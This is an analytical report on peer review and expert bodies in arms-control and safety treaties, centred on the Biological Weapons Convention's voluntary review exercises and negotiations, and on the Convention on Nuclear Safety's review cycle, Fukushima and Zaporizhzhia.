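Treaties also need updating, but a formal amendment usually requires another round of ratification. Chayes and Chayes describe two quicker methods. Negotiators can put technical rules in an annex that the parties may change by vote, or let a permanent body interpret the text. The International Monetary Fund's board, for example, used its power of interpretation to decide that the fund could attach economic conditions to its lending. With either method, expert advice can lead to a legal change within months, but only because states agreed to the procedure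 in advance.

Review and expert bodies have the hardest job when they stand in for a missing treaty. After governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests, civil society groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council. It has no authority over states, but companies that value its label follow its rules to get it. Governments have no comparable market incentive to avoid dangerous weapons research, so a body standing in for a weapons treaty would need another way to put pressure on them.

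### Wilson's emerging-technologies treaty

Wilson proposes a single binding treaty that would include expert bodies and cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, with room to add other technologies later. Wilson wants every state to join because researchers could otherwise move to a country without rules. The physicist Richard Seed, who hoped to be the first person to clone a human, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

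A body of experts would regulate these technologies in all member states, much as the Environmental Protection Agency regulates pollution in the United States. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society. The body could require permits, set laboratory safety rules or ban a technology outright.

If the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk was unacceptable, every state would have to take precautions, even without proof that the technology was dangerous. The technology's supporters would then have to rebut the concern. Where nobody could estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the experts could still require precautions against the worst case if the cost was modest. Wilson's example is a failsafe for any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

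States would keep some control. The experts' decision would stand unless a majority or two-thirds of the parties voted to overrule it. The same kind of vote could change the treaty, including to add a technology. Wilson takes the Montreal Protocol as a model but goes further, because the Protocol's parties can tighten limits by vote only on chemicals it already covers.

Wilson's "review mechanism" would rely on courts rather than on states reviewing one another. Citizens could bring disputes about catastrophic risks to special "science courts" in each country or to an international court. Judges with scientific training would have to consider minority opinions, even about dangers that nobody can safely test.

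Civil society groups could observe the treaty negotiations and later meetings, and the experts would invite public comments before any major decision that was not urgent. A separate body would organise public events and report people's views, which the experts would have to consider. Wilson thinks public participation is necessary because science alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

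The proposal deals with several weaknesses of voluntary review. Experts could act on their findings, and no single government could block them. But these powers would make the treaty very hard to agree on. States would have to let a majority of other states, advised by experts they do not control, restrict technologies with great commercial and military value. The proposal shows what expert bodies could do with strong legal backing, but it does not explain how to persuade the most reluctant governments to provide that backing.

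### When two states refuse

An invented example shows how much those governments matter. Suppose 20 states run dangerous laboratories, and their risks are independent. In a given year, 18 of them each have a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the other two each have a 5% chance.

The chance that all 20 avoid a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁸ × 0.95², or about 75.3%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 24.7%. The table shows how different reviews would change the chance of a catastrophe.

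| What happens | Chance of a catastrophe that year |
|---|---|
| No review | 24.7% |
| Review halves the risk in the two dangerous states only | 20.7% |
| Review halves the risk in the 18 states, and the other two refuse it | 17.5% |
| Review halves the risk in all 20 states | 13.1% |
| The 18 states become perfectly safe, and the other two refuse review | 9.75% |

Voluntary review is worthwhile in this example because it removes more than a quarter of the total risk, even though the two most dangerous states don't take part. But no improvement among the volunteers can bring the risk below 9.75%, and halving the risk in one of the two most dangerous states would help about five times as much as halving it in one of the others.

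Downs and colleagues suggest that a treaty might achieve more by admitting only states likely to comply, since those states could agree on stricter rules. That may be sensible for trade, where members enjoy most of the benefits themselves, but with catastrophic risks, members remain exposed to whatever happens outside the treaty. Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" overall level of compliance, but for catastrophic risks, two exceptions out of 20 may be too many.

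The example leaves out how states affect one another. Good conduct may spread, as the fisheries study suggests, so the two states that refused might improve without joining. But dangerous work might also move to them, as Seed threatened to do with cloning. If this raised the risk in each of the two from 5% to 9%, the total risk would be 24.3%, and almost all the benefit of the review would be gone. States may also share a cause of failure, such as a faulty safety device from the same supplier, in which case multiplying separate probabilities gives the wrong answer.

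It also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. A review that improved disease surveillance in the 18 states might not prevent an outbreak in the other two, but it could help contain one. In practice, nobody would know the percentages, because reviewers would learn most about the 18 states that let them in and would have to guess about the two that pose the greatest danger.

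## Biological weapons: voluntary review in place of verification

Governments turned to peer review for biological weapons after failing to agree on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which entered into force in 1975, bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins as weapons. The 1925 prohibition on using them in war still applies.

Whether a laboratory breaks the Biological Weapons Convention depends largely on its purpose. Scientists may legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine, as long as the type and quantity are justified for protection or another peaceful use. An inspector who found anthrax in a freezer would therefore have to work out why it was there, which is seldom necessary with a missile.

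### How the verification talks failed

When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention around 1970, many saw little military use for biological weapons and the Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections, so they left out verification. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992.

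In 1994 the parties set up a group to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would do little to catch cheats and would put companies' trade secrets and biodefence work (research on defending against biological attack) at risk. The talks collapsed because the other governments did not continue without the United States. The group's mandate formally remains in force. In 2022 the parties agreed that their new talks would not "supersede, supplant or change it", in a decision reprinted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

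In place of verification, the parties have confidence-building measures, mainly yearly forms describing their biodefence programmes, laboratories and laws. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (Espona, 2024) reports that 54% of the parties submitted forms in 2023. Some were incomplete or inconsistent. The convention's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has no mandate to assess the forms, and governments may keep them from the public. The 53 experts interviewed for *BWC confidence-building measures* described much the same problems.

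### From France's proposal to Revill's design

Richard Lennane, who headed the support unit, suggested peer review for the convention in the journal of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). France took up the idea in a paper for the parties' review conference in December 2011. It cited the Financial Action Task Force as a model and proposed reviewing national laws, operational planning, the security of dangerous germs and codes of conduct for scientists. But a state would be reviewed only at its own request and would take part in every stage. The proposal therefore lacked the task force's power to evaluate and list an unwilling country.

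France also paid for the UNIDIR study in which Revill set out how such a system might work. Every review would include a basic package on national laws and regulations. A government could add optional modules on export controls, laboratory safety and security, scientists' training and codes of conduct, disease detection, international assistance, or oversight of research. Revill expected the oversight module to be the most politically sensitive because it would cover biodefence and so come close to checking whether the state itself was obeying the ban.

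States would nominate the reviewers, who would work in small teams drawn from different regions. Every team would need legal expertise, and each extra module would require other specialists. The government under review would first supply more detailed information than its yearly forms contain. Revill suggested adding a short survey asking safety officers in universities and companies what precautions they took and whether staff knew the national rules. Members of the public could propose questions online.

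If the government had chosen the module on laboratory safety and security, the team could also visit laboratories. The host would pick them, though Revill thought biodefence sites and laboratories with the highest level of containment would be the logical places to start. Visitors would talk to staff and watch procedures to check whether safety and security rules worked in practice. They would not take samples or look for weapons. Revill thought many large biotechnology companies would tolerate such visits because they already let in outside auditors to certify their safety and environmental standards.

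The team would then draft a report on what rules existed, whether they were good enough and what the government should change. Officials could correct mistakes and dispute the findings, and any unresolved objections could go into an appendix. The report could set deadlines for fixing serious problems and match those problems with offers of help from other countries, which might attract poorer states that wanted better laboratories.

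Next, the reviewers would present the report to a meeting of the parties, who could ask questions and press the government to act. Revill wanted the results published and thought the system could not succeed without credible follow-up. A later review could check what the government had done.

Theresa Hitchens, then UNIDIR's director, argued in her foreword to the study for including outside experts. Universities and companies do much of the world's biological research, so reviewers from outside government might know, for example, how the best industrial laboratories manage risks.

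### The six exercises

Espona describes six peer review exercises under the convention. Most lasted two or three days, after preparations that could take months.

| Host and date | Main subject | Visitors | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, December 2013 | Rules on dangerous germs, export controls, training | Experts from 9 states | Presentations and two laboratories |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, June–November 2015 | One another's yearly forms on biodefence and national law | The three hosts only | The forms and five facilities |
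| Germany, August 2016 | Military biodefence research | More than 20 diplomats and experts | One military laboratory |
| Morocco, May 2017 | Safe and secure handling of germs | 16 foreign experts | Presentations and five institutions |
| Georgia, November 2018 | Biological research | 19 foreign experts and 3 observers | One public health laboratory |
| Kyrgyzstan, August 2022 | Draft biosafety law and international assistance | Officials from 5 states and several international organisations | Documents and presentations |

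Forty-three states parties took part in the exercises. The United States joined five, missing only the one in Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, while Germany and the United Kingdom joined three each. States in the northern hemisphere participated more than others. Espona counts four exercises with civil society participation, though her text includes Kyrgyzstan's among them and her summary table does not.

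The reviews in France, Morocco and Kyrgyzstan mainly assessed whether a country had sensible rules. Visitors in Munich and Tbilisi went further than Revill had proposed by judging whether a particular laboratory's work was consistent with the ban.

### Inside a military laboratory in Munich

Germany invited all interested parties to the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology, a military research centre it had already declared in its yearly forms. The institute has a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment. Visitors came from countries including Algeria, Indonesia, Norway and Yemen.

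Four biologists and six observers formed the visiting team. Another ten participants monitored the exercise and heard presentations on law and laboratory safety. The visiting team examined rooms and equipment, interviewed staff and asked for paper records. It could request photographs and check the site's geographical coordinates. Members also submitted written questions in advance and could ask for written answers. They wanted to know who could enter the laboratory, how it transferred germs abroad and how it handled research that someone might misuse. Inspectors would use many of the same methods, but these visitors could only ask for access.

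The visiting team wrote a summary report with help from the monitors and the institute's staff, and the participants discussed it at a final session. They concluded that the institute's activities were consistent with Germany's obligations under the convention, and thought that such visits could be a suitable way to show that a laboratory was complying. One civil society participant published a separate account, and Germany submitted a civil society observer's report to that year's review conference, so other governments did not have to rely only on the host's account.

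With full cooperation, biologists can learn a good deal about one building in three days, but much less about the country as a whole. A government with a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to run it in a laboratory it had invited twenty foreigners to visit.

### Answering an accusation in Tbilisi

Georgia had a more pressing reason to invite reviewers. In autumn 2018, Russia's defence ministry alleged that the Richard Lugar Center in Tbilisi, a public health laboratory built with American money, was a cover for weapons research. Georgia had already issued an open call for reviewers early that year. Germany's foreign ministry helped pay for the review, and the observers came from the European Union's diplomatic service, the convention's support unit and King's College London.

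On the first day the visitors toured the centre in two groups. On the second day, four experts had a security briefing and entered the Biosafety Level 3 laboratory, while the rest looked around the warehouses and an administrative complex. Staff escorted all of them. As in Munich, they could interview employees and ask to see documents.

The team's report, which Georgia and Germany attached to their own paper, described "significant transparency" and found nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Four experts who spent part of a day in one high-containment laboratory could not rule out every suspicion. But they visited the place named in the accusation and found nothing to support it, which is more than a yearly form could have offered.

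The experts' visit to Tbilisi didn't satisfy Russia. Espona quotes a Russian diplomatic note saying that one exercise, which she does not name, had created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". The note is dated 10 October 2018, five weeks before the experts arrived, so if it was about that visit, Russia had dismissed the result in advance.

### What critics say

The strongest criticism comes from a state party's representative, who anonymously told researchers at Johns Hopkins University that the assurance host governments offer is "largely illusory" because they fully control access to buildings, people and information. Espona also sees this control as a limitation. It gives hosts a sense of ownership and keeps the review relevant to their needs, but other states can learn only what the host is willing to show.

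Iran warned in 2013 that peer review might "create a false sense of assurance" about how well states were carrying out the convention. In 2022 Cuba doubted that an entirely voluntary exercise could usefully assess this. Russia questioned in 2019 whether peer review increased transparency. None of these three governments is listed as a participant in any of the six exercises.

Only eight states hosted an exercise, and most had good relations with the governments that sent reviewers. As the critics point out, a visit to a willing country reveals nothing about an unwilling one. But Iran and Russia have also been the main objectors in the recent talks on strengthening the convention, so neither is an obvious advocate for a stricter alternative.

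China's experts took part in the French and Moroccan exercises, but China said in 2022 that voluntary measures should contribute to a legally binding verification protocol "rather than hinder" it. Some other states feared that the exercises would draw time and attention away from negotiations.

The convention's history gives this fear only limited support. The protocol talks had ended twelve years before France held the first exercise, so peer review did not cause their failure. The exercises may have taken up officials' time, but they did not stop the parties from putting verification back on their agenda in 2022, after all six exercises had taken place.

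### What the organisers reply

The organisers agree that a peer review is not verification, but defend it as something governments can do in the meantime. Georgia and Germany argued in their paper on Tbilisi that a laboratory could be very open while protecting security and intellectual property. This bears on one of the American objections to the protocol in 2001. But a host that can prepare for visitors and choose what they see has a much easier task than one that must admit inspectors at short notice.

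Organisers also say that hosts learn from the reviews. The reviewers in Morocco advised the government to list dangerous materials, set up a body linking its ministries and run an awareness campaign. A year later, Morocco's National Institute of Hygiene and the US State Department held a seminar to turn the recommendations into a plan. In Kyrgyzstan, participants identified each ministry's responsibilities and helped prepare a request for foreign assistance. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands found that reading one another's forms made the forms more useful, although they did not publish the comments they exchanged.

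These benefits are plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from papers that the hosts wrote or co-wrote. After the French pilot, some participants doubted the value of peer review under the convention and said they would prefer a formal verification system.

After interviews and a document search, Espona found it unclear whether the exercises had any lasting value for transparency or for how states carry out the convention. An exercise shows conditions only at the time it is held, and it is often hard to find out whether the host later fixed the problems. Morocco's seminar is the clearest case of follow-up in the study, but even there the only evidence is a plan. The exercises included the visits and friendly discussions that Revill described but mostly lacked the later checks he thought essential.

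Espona recommends deciding before an exercise how to measure its effects. She also suggests standard templates that would specify which subjects reviewers cover and what information the host must reveal. If several states used the same template, outsiders could compare the results, a host would find it harder to leave out an awkward subject, and any departure from the template would be more obvious.

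Supporters have struggled to give the exercises an official place in the convention. In 2016, thirteen governments asked the review conference to encourage more voluntary exercises, but its final document did not include their wording. France and its partners proposed a platform for sharing lessons at the next conference, in 2022. Kyrgyzstan's exercise was still the most recent when Espona published her study in 2024.

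### The talks that began in 2022

The 2022 conference set up a working group, open to all parties, to recommend ways to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and transparency, and may consider legally binding measures. Its report is due at the next review conference in 2027, but the group decides by consensus, so any party can block it.

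By December 2025, delegations had agreed on about half of a draft report, according to CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily accounts of the talks. By the end of August 2026, they had agreed on 93.5%, including text accepted only informally. This figure overstates how close the talks were to success, because the chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, had postponed some of the hardest questions, and agreement on each paragraph depends on agreement on the whole report.

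The August session began badly, with delegations objecting in the formal meeting to wording they had accepted in informal ones (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Meyer sent them home early and told them to "think about if they want to be serious". Progress picked up when the delegations split into small groups, although those with only one person available could not follow all the discussions.

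Verification remains distant. The draft would create another working group to discuss it, so even a successful outcome in December would not start inspections. By the end of August, delegations had agreed on most of the group's topics. They had more trouble agreeing on whether it could discuss legally binding arrangements, about which the United States had raised questions.

A new scientific advisory mechanism was closer to agreement. Governments would nominate its experts, who would serve in a personal capacity, making it a hybrid expert body. A review group would report to the parties every year and compile its findings for the review conference held every five years. The mechanism could also set up temporary groups on particular subjects. Under the draft, the review conference would examine the mechanism's work and decide whether to renew its mandate, according to a United Nations transcript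 of the August session.

Yearly reports would suit a field that changes quickly. In August, Meyer pointed to recent work that used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Delegations had not settled how far the choice of experts should reflect geography and gender. They also had not decided what should happen to an expert who hid a conflict of interest, or whether to blame the government that had nominated that expert.

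The scientific mechanism is also tied politically to a second mechanism, which would help countries get equipment, training and other assistance for peaceful biology. Governments have argued for decades over trade in biological materials and technology. Many importing countries want a way to challenge other governments' refusals to sell to them, while exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales that might contribute to weapons. The United States also objected to letting donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union, pay into the assistance fund. A dispute over trade or funding could therefore hold up scientific advice on which governments largely agree.

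Peer review is a small part of the package. The October 2025 draft from the BWC Working Group encouraged states to consider voluntary transparency measures and proposed a platform to collect lessons from them, much as France and its partners had suggested. States would pay for the exercises they organised, and voluntary contributions would fund the platform. The draft acknowledged that such exercises are no substitute for verification but suggested that they could inform discussions about it. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed on the whole section on confidence-building and transparency, after changes to balance voluntary measures with updates to the yearly forms.

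Even agreed measures will need staff and money. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues that non-governmental organisations can explain technical developments to small delegations and develop practical tools for reporting. NTI is itself such an organisation and has an interest in this role, but many delegations are short of people and do need the help.

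### December 2026 and the next review conference

The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The parties' annual meeting, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, is to set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

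If the group agrees on a report, Meyer wants the review conference to put parts of it into effect immediately, because the parties might otherwise have to wait for the following conference, in 2032. If the group fails to agree, many governments may be unwilling to spend another four years on similar talks. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

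Richard Guthrie reports in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) that a few delegates have begun to wonder privately whether a different forum would be better for strengthening controls on biological weapons. He considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. Scientific advice and investigations of suspected attacks could fit there, and the protocol contains no promise of peaceful cooperation to argue over. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would be a poor basis for checking whether a state was making them.

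## Nuclear safety: peer review inside a treaty

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, under which peer review is voluntary, the Convention on Nuclear Safety legally obliges its parties to report to one another and take part in a review every three years. Nuclear safety is a demanding test of peer review, because the reviews have had to deal with both a severe accident and a war. It is not itself a global catastrophic risk, since a reactor accident would not kill a large share of humanity.

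### What the treaty requires

Governments drew up the convention after the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. They adopted it in Vienna in June 1994, at the headquarters of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets non-binding safety standards and serves as the convention's secretariat. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) required ratification by 22 states before it could take effect, including 17 with a reactor that had already started up, so countries without nuclear power could not bring it into force on their own. It took effect in October 1996.

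The convention covers civil nuclear power plants on land. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) lists the parties' main duties, such as maintaining a regulator, providing enough money and staff, assessing the safety of plants and preparing for emergencies. Burns (2012) explains in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that the convention describes these duties only in general terms and relies on peer review to encourage parties to meet them.

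Parties are also legally required to report and to attend the review meeting, but they have no legal duty to follow the reviewers' recommendations and face no sanction for ignoring them. The CNSC's *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a presentation by Canada's nuclear regulator, calls the treaty an "incentive instrument" with "no inherent enforcement mechanism".

### One review cycle

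The cycle that ended in April 2026 began in September 2024 with a meeting at which the parties divided into seven country groups. Each group combined countries with large and small nuclear programmes and countries with none. The groups change from one cycle to the next, so regulators learn different ways of working. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) require the officers who run a group to come from countries outside it.

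Each party had to submit a national report by 1 September 2025. The regulator normally writes it, with help from the companies that run the plants. A country without nuclear plants can send a short report, mainly about its laws, its regulator and its emergency plans.

Much of the review takes place in writing before the parties meet in Vienna. Until mid-December, any party could send written questions to any other, with answers due by mid-March. Canada sent 254 questions to 22 parties and received 161 from 30. France received more than 240, according to its regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

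At the meeting, each state gives a presentation to its country group and answers further questions. The group then agrees by consensus on a report that lists "challenges" for the state to work on, "suggestions" for improvement, and practices that deserve praise. Because the state under review is a full member of the group, it can resist a finding it dislikes. The OECD's bribery group avoids this problem with its rule of consensus minus one. The nuclear guidelines offer a weaker safeguard by requiring the report to include points of disagreement.

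The next national report has to cover progress on earlier findings. Canada came to the 2026 meeting with four challenges from previous meetings. Its group closed two, including one to revise Ontario's nuclear emergency plan, and added a new one to act on an independent assessment of the Canadian regulator's safety culture. Canada will have to report on the three open challenges at the next meeting, in 2029. Follow-up has been much less regular in the UN anti-corruption review.

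However, the Canadian regulator's staff observed that the process is "not always robust" and that parties sometimes draft their own challenges. A party that does this can choose a problem it has almost solved.

### The April 2026 meeting

By April 2026 the Convention on Nuclear Safety had 98 parties (97 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community). The review process is supposed to be compulsory, but the convention's *Summary Report* (2026) records that only 87 parties attended the review meeting, 13 submitted no national report and 33 asked no written questions.

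But only 37 parties have a nuclear power plant that is operating, under construction or permanently shut down, and the results change when these parties are considered separately from the rest.

| | 37 parties with plants | 61 parties without |
|---|---|---|
| Did not attend | 0 | 11 |
| Submitted no report | 0 | 13 |
| Submitted a report late | 1 (China) | 10 |
| Asked no written questions | 2 (Kazakhstan and Mexico) | 31 |
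| Answered none of the questions they received | 1 (Bangladesh) | 2 (Lebanon and Tunisia) |

Every party with a nuclear power plant reported and attended. Bangladesh's failure to answer is probably more worrying than the 13 missing reports, because Bangladesh was building its first plant, while none of the parties that failed to report had one. China's late report also matters more than Peru's, because it gave other regulators less time to study one of the world's largest nuclear programmes.

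Countries without reactors still have a reason to take part, because radioactive fallout can cross borders and the review lets them question their neighbours about their plants. Absences also make a crowded timetable harder to plan. The most important country outside the convention is probably Iran, which operates a reactor at Bushehr.

The parties asked 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. The country groups identified 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, an average of fewer than three per party that gave a presentation. They also recorded 22 "good practices" and 207 "areas of good performance", so praise slightly outnumbered criticism. These totals show that the parties did a lot of work, but not whether any reactor became safer. Counts for different countries are also hard to compare because the groups applied different standards.

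The discussions are confidential, but the national reports have become easier to obtain. Only 32 of the 72 parties due to report in 2011 had their reports posted on the IAEA's public website. Since the 2017 meeting, the IAEA has published every report within 90 days of the meeting unless the government objected.

### Missions that states invite

The convention's reviewers mostly examine documents. A government can invite an IAEA mission to have experts look at how things work in practice. The Integrated Regulatory Review Service examines a country's nuclear regulator and the laws it works under, and Operational Safety Review Teams examine how a particular plant is run. The experts, most of whom come from other IAEA member countries, compare their findings with the IAEA's safety standards and recommend improvements.

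After the Fukushima accident, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed these missions. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2014) counted 75 missions to regulators in 45 countries between 1992 and June 2013, and 284 plant missions in 34 countries since 1983, including follow-up visits. France had hosted 44 of the plant missions, and India only one. European Union law required member states to host a regulatory mission and a follow-up every ten years, but hosting was voluntary for other countries.

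IAEA officials told the auditors they did not systematically track whether countries carried out the recommendations. They learned about progress only if the host country invited them back. They also said member states had not authorised the agency to oversee nuclear safety. GAO recommended that American officials encourage the agency to track the results and publish them where feasible. The State Department agreed only in part, and questioned whether countries would still be willing to host missions.

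The treaty partly makes up for this weakness. Since 2012 its guidelines have encouraged parties to discuss the findings of IAEA missions in their national reports. Other governments can then ask what a country did about a recommendation, even though the mission was voluntary.

### Reviews by other operators

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a non-governmental organisation of the companies that run nuclear plants. In 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, 144 companies from both sides of the Cold War signed its charter. WANO sends teams from other operators to look for weaknesses in a plant's safety and reliability. The reviewers know the work well, but they are not independent of the industry, and governments have no formal part in the process.

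WANO ran its first pilot review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. According to the encyclopedia article *World Association of Nuclear Operators*, it decided in 2006 to make reviews an obligation of membership. By February 2010 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one. The duty comes from membership in a private association, so no parliament had to ratify it. It can also apply in countries outside the treaty. According to Nuclear Engineering International, WANO reviewed Iran's Bushehr plant in 2011 under a programme for reactors about to start up.

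The public doesn't see the results of WANO's reviews. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, argued that staff would stop speaking openly to reviewers if the reports were published. He thought secrecy was acceptable because national regulators enforce the minimum standards, while WANO looks for ways to go beyond them. This argument is much weaker in a country whose regulator doesn't enforce those standards.

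Some of WANO's leaders wanted more openness. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) reports that Laurent Stricker, WANO's chairman during the Fukushima accident, proposed lifting confidentiality for operators that failed to deal with problems reviewers had identified. In 2012 Vladimir Asmolov, then WANO's president, called for publishing the reviews. Stricker's successor, Jacques Regaldo, rejected the idea.

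Operators have an economic reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at one plant hurts the whole industry. William Cavanaugh, then WANO's chairman, warned members in 2007 that the risk to their businesses depended on their colleagues' plants as well as their own. Four years later, an accident in Japan led Germany to suspend 8 of its 17 reactors and vote to close all 17 by the end of 2022.

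Foreign bribery creates the opposite incentive, since companies can gain by breaking the rules. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses may be more like nuclear operators, because a leak from one could bring restrictions on all of them. But a shared reputation also gives an industry a reason to keep bad reviews secret.

### What the reviews missed at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from Japan's electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. Tsunami waves of up to about 15 metres then flooded the site and disabled all but one of its backup diesel generators. Within about three days, all three had lost adequate cooling, and their fuel was damaged. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

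An investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament concluded that the regulator and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), knew that a tsunami could cause a power failure and damage the reactors. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the danger, but did not force it to act. The regulator was part of the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged that Japan could have prevented the accident by following international standards and best practice.

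All three kinds of review had taken place in Japan before the accident:

- The convention's parties had held four regular review meetings. Their discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how hard other governments pressed Japan about its regulator or about tsunamis.
- An IAEA mission examined Japan's regulator in 2007. It raised some of the problems that IAEA experts identified again after the accident, when they criticised the regulator's lack of independence and the unclear division of responsibilities. The mission never had a follow-up.
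- Japan had hosted nine IAEA plant missions, including follow-ups, but none at Fukushima Daiichi.
- WANO had reviewed every commercial plant by 2010. But its reviews did not cover the design basis, meaning the earthquakes, floods and other events that engineers design a plant to withstand. Whether the sea wall was high enough was therefore outside their scope.

Wider reviews might have drawn attention to the sea wall, but TEPCO and the regulator already knew about the danger, so more information might not have been enough. A confidential WANO report would have gone to TEPCO, which had failed to act, and not to the people living nearby. A public report or a determined follow-up mission might have put more pressure on the government, although nobody can know whether it would have acted in time.

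WANO said that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted gaps in its work. In October 2011 its members unanimously approved reforms, which World Nuclear News described in *Moves to strengthen WANO*. The table shows the main changes.

| | Before the accident | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of plant reviews | Every six years | Every four years, with a follow-up after two |
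| Scope | Mainly day-to-day operation | Also emergency plans, severe accidents, stored fuel and some design information |
| Company headquarters | No regular review | A review of every member |
| Overall rating | None | A safety rating sent to the chief executive |
| WANO staff | About 170 in 2011 | 388 planned for 2014 |

Reviewers now consider how a plant manages the design features its safety depends on, but WANO (2015) states that they do not evaluate the design itself. When asked whether the new reviews would have caught the problems at Fukushima, Prozesky said only that WANO would have "a better chance now".

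WANO has since begun to check on plants between visits. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* describes a system that collects around 60 indicators every quarter from more than 400 reactors. A growing backlog of repairs, for example, may reveal problems at a plant before the next review team arrives.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan restructured its nuclear regulation. In Europe, operators tested on paper how their plants would withstand extreme events, national regulators checked the results, and experts from other countries reviewed them. All 14 EU countries with operating reactors took part, along with Switzerland and Ukraine. Several countries also began to plan for accidents at more than one reactor on the same site, as happened at Fukushima.

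### How an amendment became a declaration

In December 2013 Switzerland went further and proposed a legally binding amendment to the treaty. It would have required countries to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to apply these objectives to existing plants when deciding on safety improvements, which could have meant expensive work on old reactors.

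In 2014 two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposed amendment. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and now head of the IAEA, led the preparatory talks. The parties decided to proceed by consensus but could not reach it, so on 9 February 2015 they unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead of voting on the amendment.

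The United States was among the opponents. A senior American official told Reuters, in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, that ratifying an amendment would have distracted governments from getting every country to take full part in the reviews. Some diplomats also feared that a tougher treaty would put off already reluctant states. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants and that some could not have got an amendment ratified at home.

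Grossi also said that consensus would avoid having one set of rules for countries that accepted the amendment and another for the rest. But if Switzerland and its supporters had adopted stricter rules among themselves, at least some plants would have been under a stronger legal duty.

The declaration, printed in full in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), keeps much of the Swiss idea. New plants are to be designed to prevent accidents and limit radioactive releases. Countries are to assess existing plants regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. These are political commitments, and the word "reasonably" lets governments decide that an improvement costs too much. The parties also promised to cover the principles in their national reports, so the declaration is reviewed regularly, unlike most political pledges.

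In *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, an announcement by his own agency, ENSI, Wanner called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved" because major nuclear countries had not supported the amendment.

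This is one of the few cases in which governments openly chose soft law over a stronger treaty. It gives some support to the fear that review can displace binding rules, since opponents of the amendment presented participation in the reviews as the higher priority. Still, the amendment probably would not have bound the countries that opposed it. At the 2026 meeting, the parties reported that they were still following the declaration's principles, but governments' reports about themselves are weak evidence of the declaration's effect.

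### Zaporizhzhia

The convention assumes that a government controls the plants it reports on. In March 2022 Russian forces seized Ukraine's six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe. Ukraine's regulator can no longer enter the site. Russia now claims jurisdiction over the plant, including in its national report for the 2026 meeting.

Ukraine told the other parties that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of the plant. A joint statement by Euratom and 26 EU countries, published as the EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), lists ten treaty articles that Russia was preventing Ukraine from carrying out. For example, Ukraine could not inspect the plant, make sure it had enough qualified staff or check that workers followed approved procedures. The statement also warns against restarting the reactors without enough cooling water and a reliable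 power supply.

Ukraine nevertheless submitted a full report and sent 276 questions to other parties, more than Canada did. Russia also took part and gave one of the three presentations in a special session on strengthening national regulators.

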